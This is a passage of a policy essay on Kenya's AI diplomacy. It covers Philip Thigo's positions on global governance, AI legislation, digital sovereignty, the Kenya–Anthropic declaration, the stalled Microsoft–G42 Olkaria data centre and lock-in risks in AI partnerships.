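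Inclusion can also improve safety work. Testers who question a model only in English cannot know how it answers a teenager who writes in Kiswahili. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the harms of advanced AI are likely to be disproportionately severe in Africa, and that the continent needs its own experts to deal with them. Their argument fits better with Thigo's call for talent than with his remark in February 2026 that such work was for a few scientists. Kenya's presence in the network is well documented, but its influence on what the network tests is much harder to establish. The network also cannot order a company to do anything.

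Thigo told Tech Talk Africa that missed use is "always the worst", which is partly a complaint about what safety experts choose to count. An invented example shows how one might estimate the harm from inaction. Suppose a flood-warning system would save 20 lives a year, and officials hold it back for six months of testing, so 10 people die who would have been saved. Suppose also that the untested system may have a fault that would kill 100 people, and that the test would catch it. The delay then saves more lives than it loses only if the chance of such a fault is above 10%.

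Failing to use AI is not always the worst outcome, but Thigo is right that officials who consider only what could go wrong with a system will delay too often. Weighing the possible harm against the lost benefit also requires knowing how much good the system would do, and the measured gains from farm and business advice are modest so far. This comparison works badly when the harm would be irreversible, because a country that waits can still introduce a useful service later.

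The same concern now has some influence at the UN. India asked the panel to give opportunities as much attention as risks, and Ressa said members from the global majority had pressed hard for this. Bengio, who worries a great deal about losing control of AI, told the Assembly that governments acting on incomplete evidence can err by being too cautious as well as by ignoring a danger.

### Kenya's own initiatives

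The clearest case of Kenya writing international text is the first UN resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI, which Kenya proposed and the UN Environment Assembly adopted in Nairobi in December 2025. According to Opoku, the resolution instructs the UN Environment Programme to write a report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, including energy and water use, demand for minerals and electronic waste. It places no obligations on data centre owners. The resolution may suit Kenya commercially, because attention to AI's energy use favours countries with clean electricity.

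In September 2026 Thigo said Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration on AI safety, with a particular focus on protecting children. Capital FM called this an African initiative, though the two partners it named were Australia and the United Kingdom. An African position would need other African governments to help write it. The focus on children is sensible because Kenya can act to protect them through its own schools, police and courts without waiting for the companies to agree.

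Kenya has also worked on military AI, which is outside the UN panel's mandate. It was one of five co-hosts of the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding document. The Stimson Center (2026) sees the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons as one of the main things Africa could gain from global governance. But it argues that global governance is not enough, because people experience AI's harms locally, and it uses Kenya and Ethiopia as examples of the harm weak institutions do.

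### Whose voice a government carries

When Thigo says that Africa needs a voice, he usually means a seat for an African government. The people it governs may want something else. For instance, a ministry might want to use AI to monitor an election, while voters want protection from that monitoring. The UN's rules don't require a delegate to report the voters' view.

In October 2026 the Africa Public Interest AI Council set out to fill part of this gap. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) appears to describe the same body. It links the council's work to Kenya's 2027 election and shows the Kenyan journalist John-Allan Namu as a member. The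 council, which African voters did not elect, can only advise, so its influence will depend on whether governments listen.

Even so, it differs usefully from the Africa AI Council set up earlier by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. Executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange hold three of that council's eight independent seats, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*. Other seats went to people who work on African languages and AI research. Multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments, can bring in the public, but it can just as easily give a company a second way to put its views to governments.

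### Should Kenya pass an AI law yet?

Kenya could most easily bind AI companies through its own parliament, at least in what they do in Kenya. But Thigo told Tech Talk Africa that it was "not yet time" for a hard law, meaning a statute with duties that courts can enforce, because the government wanted to test a lot of things first. He also doubted that one law could cover a technology that touches education, energy, investment and tax.

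The draft bill that prompted these remarks would create an AI commissioner. It was still circulating when he spoke in 2026, and he said it was not part of the government's plan. That plan began with a set of AI principles and a national strategy, which the government launched in March 2025. Officials were still consulting the public on an AI policy, which would set the government's direction without creating offences or fines.

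There are decent reasons to wait. A broad law written around the chatbots of 2026 could soon be out of date. A foreign company can also more easily afford lawyers to handle it than a start-up in Nairobi can. If institutions are as weak as the Stimson Center suggests, a new commissioner might enforce the law badly or selectively.

But Thigo also wants measures that require a law. In the same interview he called for fines on people who spread disinformation, heavy enough to exceed what they earn from it. He said he and other members of the UN advisory body had told technology companies to label synthetic content, since the company that produces it is the first to know it is fake. Without a law, companies may ignore that request, and officials cannot fine anyone. Kenya's delegate at the UN likewise asked in June for independent oversight of AI systems and ways to audit them. Kenya could start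 requiring some of these measures at home.

His two positions fit together if he objects to a single general AI law but would accept several narrow ones. Parliament could require labels on synthetic political advertising before the 2027 election, or require companies to report serious harm to children, without deciding how to regulate every use of AI. This seems better than passing the draft bill or waiting for the policy process to finish. Narrow laws would also address a problem with his wider argument. If Kenya postpones all its own binding rules, AI companies there will mostly follow rules written by other governments or by the companies themselves.

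## Sovereignty and partnership with powerful states and firms

Kenyan law cannot make a foreign company sell the country chips or keep a model available, so Kenya has to negotiate for much of its control over AI. Thigo calls that control sovereignty, meaning that a country can control and build what matters to it and depends on others by choice. In the article he published before the Africa Forward Summit of May 2026, he wrote that sovereignty is about "interdependence, not dependence". He rejected isolation, but also wrote that no country should "outsource their intelligence".

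Kenya and a cloud company are interdependent only if each would be worse off without the other. If only Kenya would be worse off, it is dependent on the company.

In Africa Practice's *Shaping Africa’s digital destiny with Ambassador Philip Thigo*, Thigo also argued that African countries should share compute, talent and data within a continental framework. Pooling spreads the cost of chips, but it makes each country rely on its neighbours' power grids and courts as well as on American suppliers.

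Thigo's answer to that worry is trust. He told Rutkowska that a few countries would probably hold most of the data centres, and that the others should have equal access through a "safe, secure and sovereign instance", wherever the machines are. He compared this arrangement to an embassy. He said embassies are sacred spaces for the countries that own them, and nobody thinks they isolate a country. He left the legal details to a white paper that his office was writing.

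If Uganda kept its health records in a Nairobi data centre under an embassy arrangement, Ugandan law would govern the records, Ugandan officials would hold the encryption keys, and Kenyan police could not search the machines. Estonia already keeps backups of government databases in Luxembourg on similar terms. The host could still cut the power, though, and encryption protects stored records better than records in use, because a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. If an American company ran the centre, American courts could also order it to hand over data it controlled, even data stored abroad, regardless of any agreement between Uganda and Kenya.

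### What the summit promised

Writing about the summit that Ruto and Macron hosted in Nairobi, Thigo said a digital agreement between Africa and France should be "a construction plan" and not a communiqué. It should fund regional computing and green data centres, build joint research capacity, provide two-way training and commit France to supporting African participation in setting standards. He did not object to opening Africa's market but wanted Africans to set the terms.

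The leaders adopted much of his vocabulary. People Daily reported that the declaration calls for investment "across the full digital and AI stack". TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* quotes a commitment to mobilise public and private money for broadband, computing capacity, regional data centres and clean energy. According to The Youth Cafe's *Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration*, the leaders also backed African language models, local datasets and open-weight systems.

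This is closer to a communiqué by Thigo's own test. Promising to mobilise investment means promising to look for money, and the sentence containing the promise gives no sum, site or date. Techweez (2026) reported that the leaders asked France and Kenya to raise the issue of high borrowing costs at the G7 summit in June, so they knew the financing was missing. The Brief's *Big pledges, real impact?* (2026) pointed out that Kenya has signed many promising international agreements and has struggled to carry them out.

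### Talent as the shortest path

Thigo's May article claims that sovereignty is only talk if any layer of the stack is missing, and also that talent is "the shortest path to sovereignty". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a country with good engineers but no chips would be on the shortest path to sovereignty and yet, by the first claim, have no sovereignty.

The two claims are compatible if the first describes the goal and the second describes how to reach it, and if renting compute counts as having that layer. Skilled people can rent compute on better terms because they can adapt an open-weight model, judge an offer of computing capacity and move a service from one supplier to another. Thigo also wrote that young Africans' ambition must be matched with infrastructure, financing and research networks, so he does not think talent is enough.

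On this reading, a country that starts with talent is not yet sovereign by Thigo's own standard, and may not be for many years. Even when it gets there, it will hold some layers only through contracts that a supplier could end or a foreign government could block. Thigo knows this, since he complained to Tech Talk Africa about companies that tell governments, "even if you have the money, I will not sell you". Sovereignty then becomes a matter of degree, and a practical measure is how long a country could keep its hospitals' or farmers' AI services running after its main supplier left.

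Talent can depend on foreign companies as well. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*, wrote that staff learned of the decision on 12 October. The engineers keep their skills, and Kenyan companies may hire some of them. But Microsoft had been paying for part of Kenya's talent layer and could stop at any time.

### Bargaining with a $3 trillion company

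Thigo said that a country with a GDP under $100 billion cannot be an equal partner of a company worth $3 trillion, and added that the company's home government may be backing it. Kenya's GDP is above $100 billion, but most African economies are far smaller. Size matters mainly because it affects each side's alternatives. If a large cloud company fails to reach an agreement with Kenya, it can build in another country with little loss, whereas Kenya has only a handful of suppliers to turn to.

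Thigo's first answer is to send negotiators who understand the technology. He said anyone who negotiates over compute and thinks it means only chips is "lost", because the deal also has to cover things like electricity, networks and software. He warned that uninformed officials get a bad deal, blame the company and sometimes end up with a white elephant. His advice is sensible, fairly cheap to follow and helps a government avoid a bad contract, but it doesn't give the company a reason to offer good terms.

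He also wants governments to treat the largest firms almost as they treat other countries. By his figures, TikTok has 17 million Kenyan users and Meta 15 million, and Kenyans spend four hours and 13 minutes a day on social media, which he called the most in the world. He talks to the companies regularly to settle conflicts between their community rules and Kenyan law before they become confrontations. Regular contact probably helps when a problem is urgent. But the comparison with countries can mislead, because a state can tax a company, fine it or take it to court, which it cannot do to another state. A government that gets used to treating firms as equals may be slow to use those powers.

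Thigo refuses to choose between the United States and China. He told Tech Talk Africa that Kenya wants whatever is "best of class", and that in AI this means American firms. His office had been talking to Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and he wanted to combine those talks into a single partnership covering cloud services, compute, research and talent.

The policy is weaker than it sounds if Kenya tells American firms in advance that they are the best, because a seller offers better terms when it believes the buyer might go elsewhere. Kenya has also leaned towards Washington in practice. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Munga (2026) reports that William Kabogo, Kenya's information minister, announced talks with the United States on "integration into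 the American AI stack". Munga wants Washington to offer Kenya a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement like those it has signed with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. No African country has one. Such a deal is not very secure even for a close ally, as the United States paused the British one during a wider trade dispute.

Munga's paper also shows why Kenya has some leverage. China dominates Africa's digital infrastructure and pledged $50 billion to the continent in 2024, part of it for digital projects. American strategists therefore see Kenya, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa as swing states that could adopt American or Chinese technology, and Kenya has this leverage only while the choice remains open.

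Other partners make the refusal to choose more credible. Whitehead (2026) reports in *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* that Kenya has an AI partnership with Italy and India, and that in November 2026 it agreed with the European Union to link their AI industries and explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. Open-weight Chinese models also help, because Kenyan developers can use them without an agreement between governments.

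### The Anthropic declaration

In July 2026 Thigo met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Afterwards Thigo said Kenya could help shape "a different model" of working with frontier AI companies, built on trust, local capability and safety by design (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*).

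Two months later, on 22 September, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York during the UN General Assembly. Korir Sing'oei signed for Kenya and Elizabeth Kelly for Anthropic, with Thigo as a witness. According to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), the two sides agreed to cooperate on skills, research, public services, safety testing, and uses of AI in education and health. Ministries can negotiate their own programmes with Anthropic under this framework.

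Neither Kenya nor Anthropic has committed much yet. Diarra (2026) reports in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* that the declaration comes with no funding and that Kenya has not funded its AI strategy either. So far, Anthropic has gained an introduction to Kenyan ministries in return for its attention to the country. Any real obligations will be in the programme agreements.

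The clearest terms concern data. Kenyan law will govern any government data that later programmes use, and the declaration leaves Kenya's authority over its public data unchanged. This is close to the embassy idea, although Kenya's data protection law would probably have covered much of that data anyway. Anthropic keeps control of Claude, including its price and how long it stays available, even if Kenya's clinics or schools come to rely on it.

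Other governments got more specific promises. In Rwanda, Anthropic agreed to give government developers model access, training and prepaid usage credits. With Australia, Anthropic (2026) agreed to share findings about the risks of new models and take part in joint safety tests, and it announced AUD$3 million in partnerships with research institutions. Kenya belongs to the same network of safety institutes as Australia, so it could reasonably ask for the same safety findings. Sharing them would require little of Anthropic and would give Kenyan experts material to work on.

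### The Olkaria data centre

The Olkaria plan involved far more money. In May 2024, during Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre powered by geothermal energy. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) places the site beside the Olkaria steam fields, in an industrial park belonging to KenGen, the Kenyan electricity company. The two companies were to split the cost, and Kenya was to provide land, terms for buying power and help with regulation. G42 would lead construction, and the centre would run Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

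By December 2026 the project was stalled, though nobody had formally cancelled it. It was due to open in May 2026, but the developers had not broken ground by September 2025. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) described it in May as unlikely to go ahead. John Tanui, a senior official in the information ministry, insisted that it was "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer. Four months later, Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

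Ruto attributed the delay to electricity, saying the centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which relies on Bloomberg reporting, attributes it to a disagreement over money. Microsoft wanted Kenyan public bodies to commit to buying a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the government would not promise as much as the company asked.

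The second, financial explanation is more convincing for the first phase. A data centre costs very roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding chips, so $1 billion would pay for about 100 megawatts at most. Ruto's figure of 1,000 megawatts probably describes a much later expansion. He also had reason to stress electricity, because he was defending a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects. Semafor's account also supports the financial explanation, since officials said the National Treasury never approved the funding the technology ministry had requested.

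A purchase guarantee moves the risk of an empty data centre from the company to taxpayers. If Kenya had promised to buy $100 million of computing a year and its ministries needed only $30 million, the state would have paid Microsoft $70 million a year for capacity it didn't use. Kenya has too little computing work to fill large facilities, as Thigo himself says, so the government was probably right to refuse. But the refusal lost Kenya investment and did some damage to its reputation, while Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa.

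The plan would also have given Kenya less control than the site's location suggests. Olkaria was almost the reverse of the embassy model, because a foreign company would have run machines on Kenyan soil. Kenya would have gained jobs, faster connections and perhaps some legal power over the site, but Microsoft would still have set Azure's prices and decided who could use it.

A smaller centre might suit both sides better. The Next Web suggests that G42 could pay for most of it and rent space to Microsoft, and the experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) favour smaller sites across the continent. A subsidiary of the phone company Airtel Africa is already building one such site, a 44-megawatt centre near Nairobi.

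### When a partnership becomes dependence

Critics argue that such deals deepen the dependence Thigo wants to escape. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, compares them to tied aid, which obliged poor countries to spend aid money on the donor's own goods and raised the cost of projects by an estimated 15 to 30%. AI companies can get a similar result without such a condition. A ministry accepts free credits, builds its records and working habits around one company's model, and then finds it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

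Suppose a ministry pays $600,000 a year after the free period, and a rival offers an equally good service for $400,000. Switching would save the ministry $600,000 over three years. If moving its data and retraining its staff costs $900,000, it will stay and overpay. If it has kept its data in open formats and the move costs $100,000, it can leave, so the first company has a good reason to lower its price.

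The reply is that a country that refuses these deals may have less. This applies Thigo's argument about missed use to partnerships. George accepts that the help could do real good, and notes that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers. Refusal also wouldn't make Kenya independent, because many Kenyans already use foreign chatbots on terms their government had no part in setting.

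That reply is a strong argument against refusing every deal, but it does not justify accepting any deal on offer. A hospital system may need years to change suppliers, even though a person can change chatbots in a minute. Governments that have the engineers to run open-weight models also have a third choice for some tasks.

George asks how a deal handles data, what the service will cost after the credits end, and whether the government has a right to leave. She also wants the terms to be public. Kenya could also seek a limit on guaranteed purchases, which were the problem at Olkaria, and a requirement that Kenyan staff learn to run the system without the supplier. A ministry can insist on such terms fairly easily until it moves its records, after which it becomes much harder.

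Kenya's health agreement with the United States shows how much a government may have to accept when it needs the money. The five-year framework is worth about $2.5 billion, up to $1.6 billion of it from the United States, and gives American officials access to Kenyan health information systems. On 9 October 2026, Kenya's Court of Appeal let the government go ahead while a legal challenge to the framework, including its data terms, continued. The Anthropic declaration puts Kenya under much less pressure because no money depends on it, so the first ministry to negotiate a programme can hold out for a known price and a way to leave.
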